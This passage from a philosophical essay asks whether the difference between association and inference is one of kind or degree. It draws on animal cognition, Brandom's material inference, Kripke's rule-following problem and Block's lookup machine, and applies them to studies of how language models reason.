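Scalena and colleagues kept only problems that the model got wrong without a chain of thought and where written reasoning greatly increased its confidence. The results are good evidence that the earlier steps can matter, but they don't show how often models need written steps. The researchers also warn that later steps might have uses they did not measure, such as helping with follow-up questions.

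Some of the earlier steps look like real changes of direction, in which a model became confident of one answer and later replaced it with another. On one set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's reasoning was about 688 tokens long when this happened, compared with 306 when it didn't. These changes partly support Goedecke's view that reasoning models reconsider their approach. But words such as "wait" are not reliable evidence of reconsideration, because models also used them after their answer had settled.

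OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Those that contain new results with machine-checked proofs show that the system can do more than repeat stored proofs. They leave open whether any single step was an inference, and how much of the success came from making many attempts and keeping the ones that worked.

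## Is the difference between association and inference one of kind or of degree?

It makes sense to ask whether a particular step was an inference only if inferences differ from other steps in some definite way. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think they do, because only inferences follow a logical rule built into the thinker. Several philosophers and linguists doubt that the line is sharp, or would draw it somewhere else.

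### Lions, giraffes and sand

Lions in Africa don't usually hunt giraffes, because a giraffe's kick can crush a lion's skull. But lions in Tanzania's Selous Game Reserve have reportedly learned that giraffes in a sandy river bed can get stuck or trip, which makes them worth hunting. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses this example in *Rational Inference* to argue that animals can reason without language (described in Kever, 2017, *Do animals think rationally?*).

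Buckner thinks a practical inference is basically a judgement about what category something belongs to. On his account, a lion hunting a giraffe compares the whole situation with others and classes it as a good chance to hunt because it is similar in ways that matter. The lion doesn't need a thought like "if a giraffe is on sand, it will fall". Its judgement can be rational both because it depends on the lion's own reasons for acting and because the features it uses fit the lion's environment, where soft sand does make giraffes stumble. Buckner also argues that some animals have an internal signal of how confident they are, which helps them choose between options.

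If Buckner is right, inference doesn't require a logical rule or sentence-like thoughts. It would be a flexible form of what image classifiers do when they label a picture by its similarity to others, and flexibility comes in degrees.

The lions are weak evidence for this, because an animal can learn to respond to a combination of cues, such as a giraffe with sand under it, after one or two lucky kills. A better test would be whether these lions would attack a giraffe in deep mud. A lion that had learned that poor footing matters should attack, while one that had learned only what a giraffe on sand looks like might not. Buckner's other main example has a similar problem. Elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park distinguish Maasai men, who sometimes kill elephants, from Kamba men and from women and children of both groups, who pose no threat. Two groups, two sexes and two ages make only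 eight combinations, so an elephant could learn which one is dangerous without any inference.

Other experiments test animals on combinations they have never met. Blaisdell (2018), in *Rationality*, describes rats and pigeons that learn how A is related to B, and B to C, and infer how A is related to C. To use invented numbers, suppose a tone comes 10 seconds after a light and, in separate trials, food comes 4 seconds before the tone. The food should then come 6 seconds after the light. Links from light to tone and from tone to food could make an animal think of food when it saw the light, but they contain no information about time. An animal that looked for food at the right moment would have to combine the two intervals. Blaisdell attributes such inferences to a cognitive map that combines separate experiences.

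Even if Buckner is right that some categorisation is inference, it may still differ in kind from applying a rule. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) describes evidence that people categorise things in two ways. They can apply an explicit rule, such as "anything with long legs and no spots is a flug", or judge overall similarity across many features. Doing another task at the same time interferes with applying a rule but hardly affects judging similarity. Learning by similarity requires feedback, and swapping the positions of the response buttons makes it worse. People can report the rule they applied, but are often wrong about which features they used to judge similarity. These results would be hard to explain if applying a rule were just a more flexible way of judging similarity.

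### A continuum of transitions

Laukaityte and Colombo go further than Buckner in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*. They define an inference as a transition, from one representation to another, that we can evaluate as rational given information relevant to the organism. On this definition, parts of a brain and non-human organisms could make inferences, and perhaps some artificial systems could too. Scientists already talk about inference this broadly. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz described ordinary perception as drawing unconscious conclusions.

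Laukaityte and Colombo argue that there is plausibly a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language. Where a transition falls on it depends on the kind of system it occurs in, the information it draws on and what the system does with the result. This is their reply to critics who might object that their account confuses inference with association.

But these factors can vary separately, so it isn't clear that they form a single scale. A person can unconsciously apply modus ponens to a number that flashed by too quickly to see, which is a structured transition but not a conscious one. A person can also go from "this coffee shop is cold" to "Russia should annex Idaho", conscious of both thoughts even though they have no logical connection. Neither transition is obviously closer to inference.

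A gradual change can also be a change from one kind of process to another. Partway through training, Nanda and colleagues' network contained both a memorised solution and a procedure for adding, rather than a single method halfway between them, and the researchers could measure what each did alone.

In a comment on Laukaityte and Colombo's article, Paul Bello argues for keeping sharp boundaries. He says deliberate reasoning seems more flexible than the brain's automatic processes and may use more abstract information. He also suggests that consciously working with premises is a capacity that a creature either has or lacks. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, similarly treat inference as something a whole person does. Their example is someone who thinks her keys are either in her bag or in her jacket, remembers they aren't in her jacket, and concludes they are in her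 bag. Whether a whole person does something distinguishes her reasoning from what her visual system does, but not from association, because "salt" can also bring "pepper" to a person's mind. The distinction between persons and their parts would also be difficult to apply to a language model, since there is no agreement on whether anything in it corresponds to a person.

### Inferences that depend on content

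Some philosophers accept that inference is special but deny that it depends on logical form. Robert Brandom's example is the step from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh". The inference is good because of what "west" and "east" mean, and it would fail if we replaced "west" with "north". Following Wilfrid Sellars, philosophers call such inferences "material".

Defenders of the rule-based account can reply that the inference has a hidden premise, namely that if one place is west of another, the second is east of the first. With this premise, the step is an ordinary case of modus ponens. But Lewis Carroll's tortoise shows that we can't always demand another premise before we allow someone to draw a conclusion. Thinkers must be able to take some steps without one, and it isn't obvious why only logical steps should qualify.

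Brandom also uses good inferences to explain logical form, which reverses the usual order of explanation. He holds that an inference is good because of its logical form if it is good and stays good whatever we substitute for its non-logical words. To apply this test, we must already be able to recognise which of the resulting inferences are good. If we instead keep "west" and "east" fixed and change only the places, the Pittsburgh inference is good because of what we might call its geographical form.

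This makes the difference look like one of degree, because steps vary in how much we can change without spoiling them.

| Step | What has to stay | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| From "every cloud has a silver" to "lining" | The wording | Almost nothing |
| From "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" | "Dog" and "barks" | The dog |
| From "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh" | "West" and "east" | The places |
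| From "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" to "the streets are wet" | "If" | Both claims |

However, the idiom differs from the other steps in more than its narrow range. Each of the others goes from one or more claims to a claim that they support. If someone doubts that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh, we can give the reason that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton. "Every cloud has a silver" is not a claim, and neither is "lining", so the first can't be a reason to believe the second. Completing an idiom is therefore not a material inference, although it depends on content.

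The whole saying can be a premise, as when someone thinks, "Every cloud has a silver lining, so some good may come of losing this job." A person can also infer how an idiom ends. A quiz contestant might recognise the first words of a proverb, remember that it ends with "lining", and conclude that "lining" is the answer. Her premises and conclusion would be claims about words. But a model can produce "lining" from stored wording without representing any such claims, and the studies of idioms did not test whether models represent them.

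Material inference doesn't remove the difference in kind, because Brandom still distinguishes responding reliably from making a claim. A parrot might learn to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as a person. Brandom denies that the parrot has made a claim, because it doesn't understand what something's being red implies or rules out. An image classifier that only produces the label "train" seems to be in the same position. In *La agencia intencional no humana a la luz de razones*, Crelier explains that for Brandom only creatures that have language and can give and understand reasons are intentional agents, but argues that evidence about animals undermines parts of Brandom's argument.

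There may also be a less demanding way to treat one thing as support for another. Melis, in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, suggests that animals and people can take premises to support a conclusion without reflecting on it. If so, a lion might make a material inference from sand to an easy kill. We would still need more evidence that the lion used the sand as a reason than its response to a combination of cues.

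### From "dog" to "barks"

The direct step from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is harder to classify than either the idiom or modus ponens. Both thoughts are claims, and the first supports the second. But the step is content-specific in Shea's sense, because its reliability depends on a fact about dogs.

Shea's book adds that the information that dogs bark is only implicit in the person's tendency to go from one thought to the other. Shea compares this to a computer program, described by Gallistel and King, that multiplies any number by 3.14159. The program can calculate a circle's circumference from its diameter, but it doesn't look up pi anywhere, so other programs can't use the value.

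Shea equated associations with content-specific steps in an earlier paper, but in the book he distinguishes steps like the one about Fido from bare associations, such as "tree" bringing to mind "palm" and then "wrist". People take the step about Fido when they are trying to work out what is true, not when their thoughts are wandering. The step also depends on the complete thought. Someone who goes from "Moby is a whale" to "Moby is a mammal" would not reach the same conclusion from "Moby is not a whale", although that sentence also contains the word "whale".

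Shea therefore finds the usual division between rules and associations unhelpful. One reason is that a step can be "associative" in one sense but not in another. The step from "dog" to "barks" is like a rule because it works on structured thoughts and covers any dog, but it is also like an association because it probably comes from experience and reflects what usually happens. Shea instead asks separately how the thoughts are structured and what makes the step between them reliable.

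He admits that whether people take such direct steps is an empirical question. Some of the evidence comes from Lea, Mulligan and Walton, who in 2005 measured how long people took to read sentences in a story. In one story, Nathan's car has broken down. Readers learn that he won't be able to give his speech if he arrives after the food has been served, and later that people were halfway through the meal when he got back. The groom's mother then compliments him on his speech. Readers who had worked out that he missed his chance should slow down at this sentence. Readers did slow down if the conditional had come shortly before the news of his arrival, or if something reminded them of it, but not if they had read it ten sentences earlier without a reminder. By contrast, someone who reads that an angry man threw a delicate porcelain vase at a wall will slow down if the vase is later intact, even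 without being told that such vases break.

The story about Nathan suggests that people need to have a conditional in mind to reach some conclusions. The vase example is weaker evidence that they can reach others without one, because readers might quickly and unconsciously recall that porcelain breaks and use this as a premise. Shea also cites an experiment by Solomon and Barsalou in which people judged whether one thing was part of another. They recognised more quickly that a horse has a mane when the false pairs were unrelated, such as pliers and river, than when they were related, such as donkey and mule. When the false pairs were unrelated, people could apparently answer by checking whether the two concepts were directly connected. But concepts that are merely associated are also directly connected, so the experiment doesn't show that people went from one complete thought to another.

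Suppose people do take these direct steps. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not count the step about Fido as an inference, because it doesn't follow a logical rule. Brandom could count it as a material inference if the person understood the first claim as a reason for the second. She might show this by changing her mind on learning that Fido is a basenji, a breed that rarely barks. According to Smithies, an inference requires only the right kind of causal connection between a person's premises and conclusion, so a step that follows no logical rule could still be an inference.

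The same example suggests a test for language models. A model with only a link between the words "dog" and "barks" would tend to make "barks" more probable after "Fido is not a dog, so Fido" as well. A model that inferred one complete claim from another should not do this. Failing the test would be good evidence that the model relied largely on the link between the words. Passing would not prove that the model was making a material inference, because it could have learned separate patterns for sentences with "not".

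### Phrases with open slots

Language may contain many patterns that are neither fixed phrases nor general rules. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, use "rule" for a generalisation with variables that anything of the right type can fill, regardless of context, frequency or similarity. They argue that natural languages are made up of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function, rather than rules. Some constructions are single words or fixed idioms, while others have slots that speakers can fill in new ways.

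One of their examples is a time period followed by "ago". The time period is usually a phrase like "three years", but people also understand "three rest stops ago", because the construction leads them to treat rest stops as a measure of time. A rule that accepted only time periods would exclude this phrase, and widening it to accept any noun would not explain what the phrase means.

Rules can also predict meanings and phrases that English doesn't have. If "green" picked out green things, a green cube and green tea would both be green, but green tea is closer to yellow. Someone who learns the invented verb "dax" can work out that "dax twice" means to dax two times, but "think twice" means to hesitate. English speakers can look up a number and look down on a person, but they can't look up on someone. Weissweiler and colleagues argue that when language models fail to follow strict rules in such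 cases, they may be behaving as people do.

The idiom "every cloud has a silver lining" has a slot where "cloud" appears. We can say that every delay or every redundancy has a silver lining, and other speakers will understand. A model that completes "every delay has a silver" with "lining" may never have seen that exact sentence, but it still relies on part of a stored phrase. It would be odd to say that the model has moved from association to inference because it can handle a new word in one slot. A phrase could have two or three slots, each accepting a wider range of words, and no additional slot would obviously turn the phrase into a rule.

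Shea's distinction can accommodate this if we apply it to different parts of a phrase. Someone who understands "three rest stops ago" can probably understand "two songs ago", so the construction is fairly general across its fillers. But this knowledge doesn't help with "think twice", because speakers have to learn each construction separately. Shea describes the distinction as graded.

However, these examples don't rule out general rules. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that a completely abstract rule could exist as a limiting case, and that mathematics, logic and programming languages rely on rules. They are writing about how people produce and understand language, and drawing a conclusion is a different task, even when someone does it in words. A person might need hundreds of constructions to understand "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained", but only one rule to conclude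 that the streets are wet.

A phrase can gradually cover more cases without becoming an inference. Filling "every delay has a silver" with "lining" completes a sentence, as would filling a phrase with ten slots, but neither gives one claim as support for another. Fixed and open phrases differ in how general a step is, which is separate from whether the step goes from premises to a conclusion.

### Which rule is it following?

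Saul Kripke's problem about rules threatens even the clearest examples. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All the sums she has done fit addition, but they also fit another operation, which Kripke calls "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

When asked for 68 + 57, she should answer 125 if she has been adding all along, but 5 if she has been following quus. Nothing in her past answers shows which operation she meant. Kripke argues that her present tendencies don't settle it either, because some numbers are too large for her to add in a lifetime, and because people also tend to make mistakes, so how she would answer can differ from how she should.

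Neural networks provide an extreme example. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113 but left out about 8,939 pairs of numbers. An operation could match every training answer and still give any of 113 answers to each of these pairs, so 113⁸⁹³⁹ operations fit the training data, a number with more than 18,000 digits. The training answers alone give no logical reason to choose addition over the others.

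We can get much better evidence by testing the other pairs and examining the network's internals. To follow a rule like quus, the trained network would need to detect large numbers and override the result it gets by combining angles. Neither the tests nor the interventions showed any sign of this.

Kripke would not be satisfied with a mechanism, because mechanisms are finite too and can break down. We can call something a breakdown only if we already know what the machine was supposed to do. With a calculator, we can ask its designers. Nanda and colleagues designed the task, but nobody designed the method their network learned, so it is less clear what would count as a malfunction in that method.

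This is a serious problem for the claim that a system has exactly one rule, but less so for the claim that using a rule differs from retrieving a stored answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum already accept that people have both modus ponens and a related rule, modus schmonens. A system that computes a sum differs from one that looks it up, even if the first system's behaviour is consistent with many different operations.

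Another response is to deny that reasoning is essentially a matter of following rules, as Valaris does in *What Reasoning Might Be*. He thinks that reasoning must reflect the reasoner's own view of her evidence, and that an account based on meaning can explain this better than one based on rules. If he is right, Kripke's problem doesn't threaten reasoning directly. But it also arises for an account based on meaning, since Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus".

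### A machine with every answer in a table

Despite Kripke's problem, Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives a reason to judge systems by their internal processes as well as by what they do. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation that could take place within a fixed time, such as an hour. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. It could discuss a novel or solve a puzzle as well as a person could, but only by looking up replies that the programmers had already worked out. Block concludes that the machine is not intelligent, so intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

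Nobody could build the machine. Suppose that a conversation lasts 10,000 tokens and that there are only two sensible choices at each point. The number of conversations is then

2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹⁰,

while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Some philosophers distrust our intuitions about a machine so far removed from anything that could exist. Block's argument needs only the possibility in principle, because it is directed against people who define intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour.

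A table of all the sums modulo 113 illustrates the same point and could be built. It could give the same answers as a network that calculated with angles, but engineers can check how the two differ. Changing one entry in the table would affect one answer, while removing a frequency from the network could affect many.

Kripke and Block agree that behaviour alone doesn't settle what a system is doing, but they disagree about how far its internal processes can help. Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about the mechanism determines which rule the system should follow. Block needs only the weaker claim that some processes are intelligent and others are not. His example supports looking inside a model, but it doesn't favour the rule-based account, because a machine that reasoned only by material inference would also differ from his lookup table.

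Large language models are far too small to store a ready-made reply to every conversation, as Block's machine does. But they could still use lookup tables for parts of a task, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do for the last digits of a sum. Whether the whole process counts as reasoning depends on how the parts fit together, and Block's example doesn't establish how much of a process can be lookup before it stops being reasoning.

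### Which claims need a theory of inference?

Some of these disputes are about what happens in a system, and others are about what to call it. Patronnikov's *The representational structure of implicit attitudes* distinguishes two approaches to inference that help to separate them. The mental-process approach, which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take, defines inference by the psychological structure behind a transition. The epistemic approach defines it by how the conclusion's justification depends on the premises, whatever process connects them.

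The philosopher Susanna Siegel takes the epistemic approach but treats association and inference as mutually exclusive. In *Associative Inferential Transitions, or One Problem with Siegel's Response Hypothesis*, Patronnikov argues that some associative transitions meet her standard for inference. Suppose someone associates dogs with barking and believes on a guess that Fido is a dog. If this leads her to believe that Fido barks, her new belief is no better justified than the guess. The conclusion depends on the premise in the way Siegel's account seems to require, even if only an association connects them. Patronnikov suggests that a step can therefore be both an association and an inference. On the mental-process approach, the same step would be only an association.

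Even the epistemic approach may not give a clean division. Malmgren (2018), in *Varieties of Inference?*, describes apparently justified beliefs that fit neither of the usual categories, inferential and non-inferential justification. Her argument is about justification, so it doesn't show that the processes that produce beliefs lack clear differences.

The table separates what remains true after each objection from what depends on a particular theory.

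| Objection | What survives it | What needs a theory |
|---|---|---|
| Animals infer by judging similarity | People categorise by similarity and by explicit rules in different ways | Whether judging similarity can be inference |
| Transitions lie on a continuum | Researchers can sometimes separate two mechanisms in one system | Where on the continuum inference begins |
| Some good inferences depend on content | Completing an idiom doesn't give one claim as support for another | Whether the direct step from "dog" to "barks" is an inference |
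| Phrases can have open slots | A phrase can become more general without having premises or a conclusion | How general a pattern must be to count as a rule |
| Finite behaviour fits many rules | Looking up an answer differs from computing it | What makes one rule the correct description of a system |

Experiments on networks can support or undermine most of the claims in the middle column, because these concern mechanisms and the cases they cover. But experiments can't decide between Brandom's account and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's. If researchers found that a model went directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", used complete claims, and stopped drawing that conclusion when it learned that Fido was a basenji, the two accounts could still differ on whether it had made an inference.
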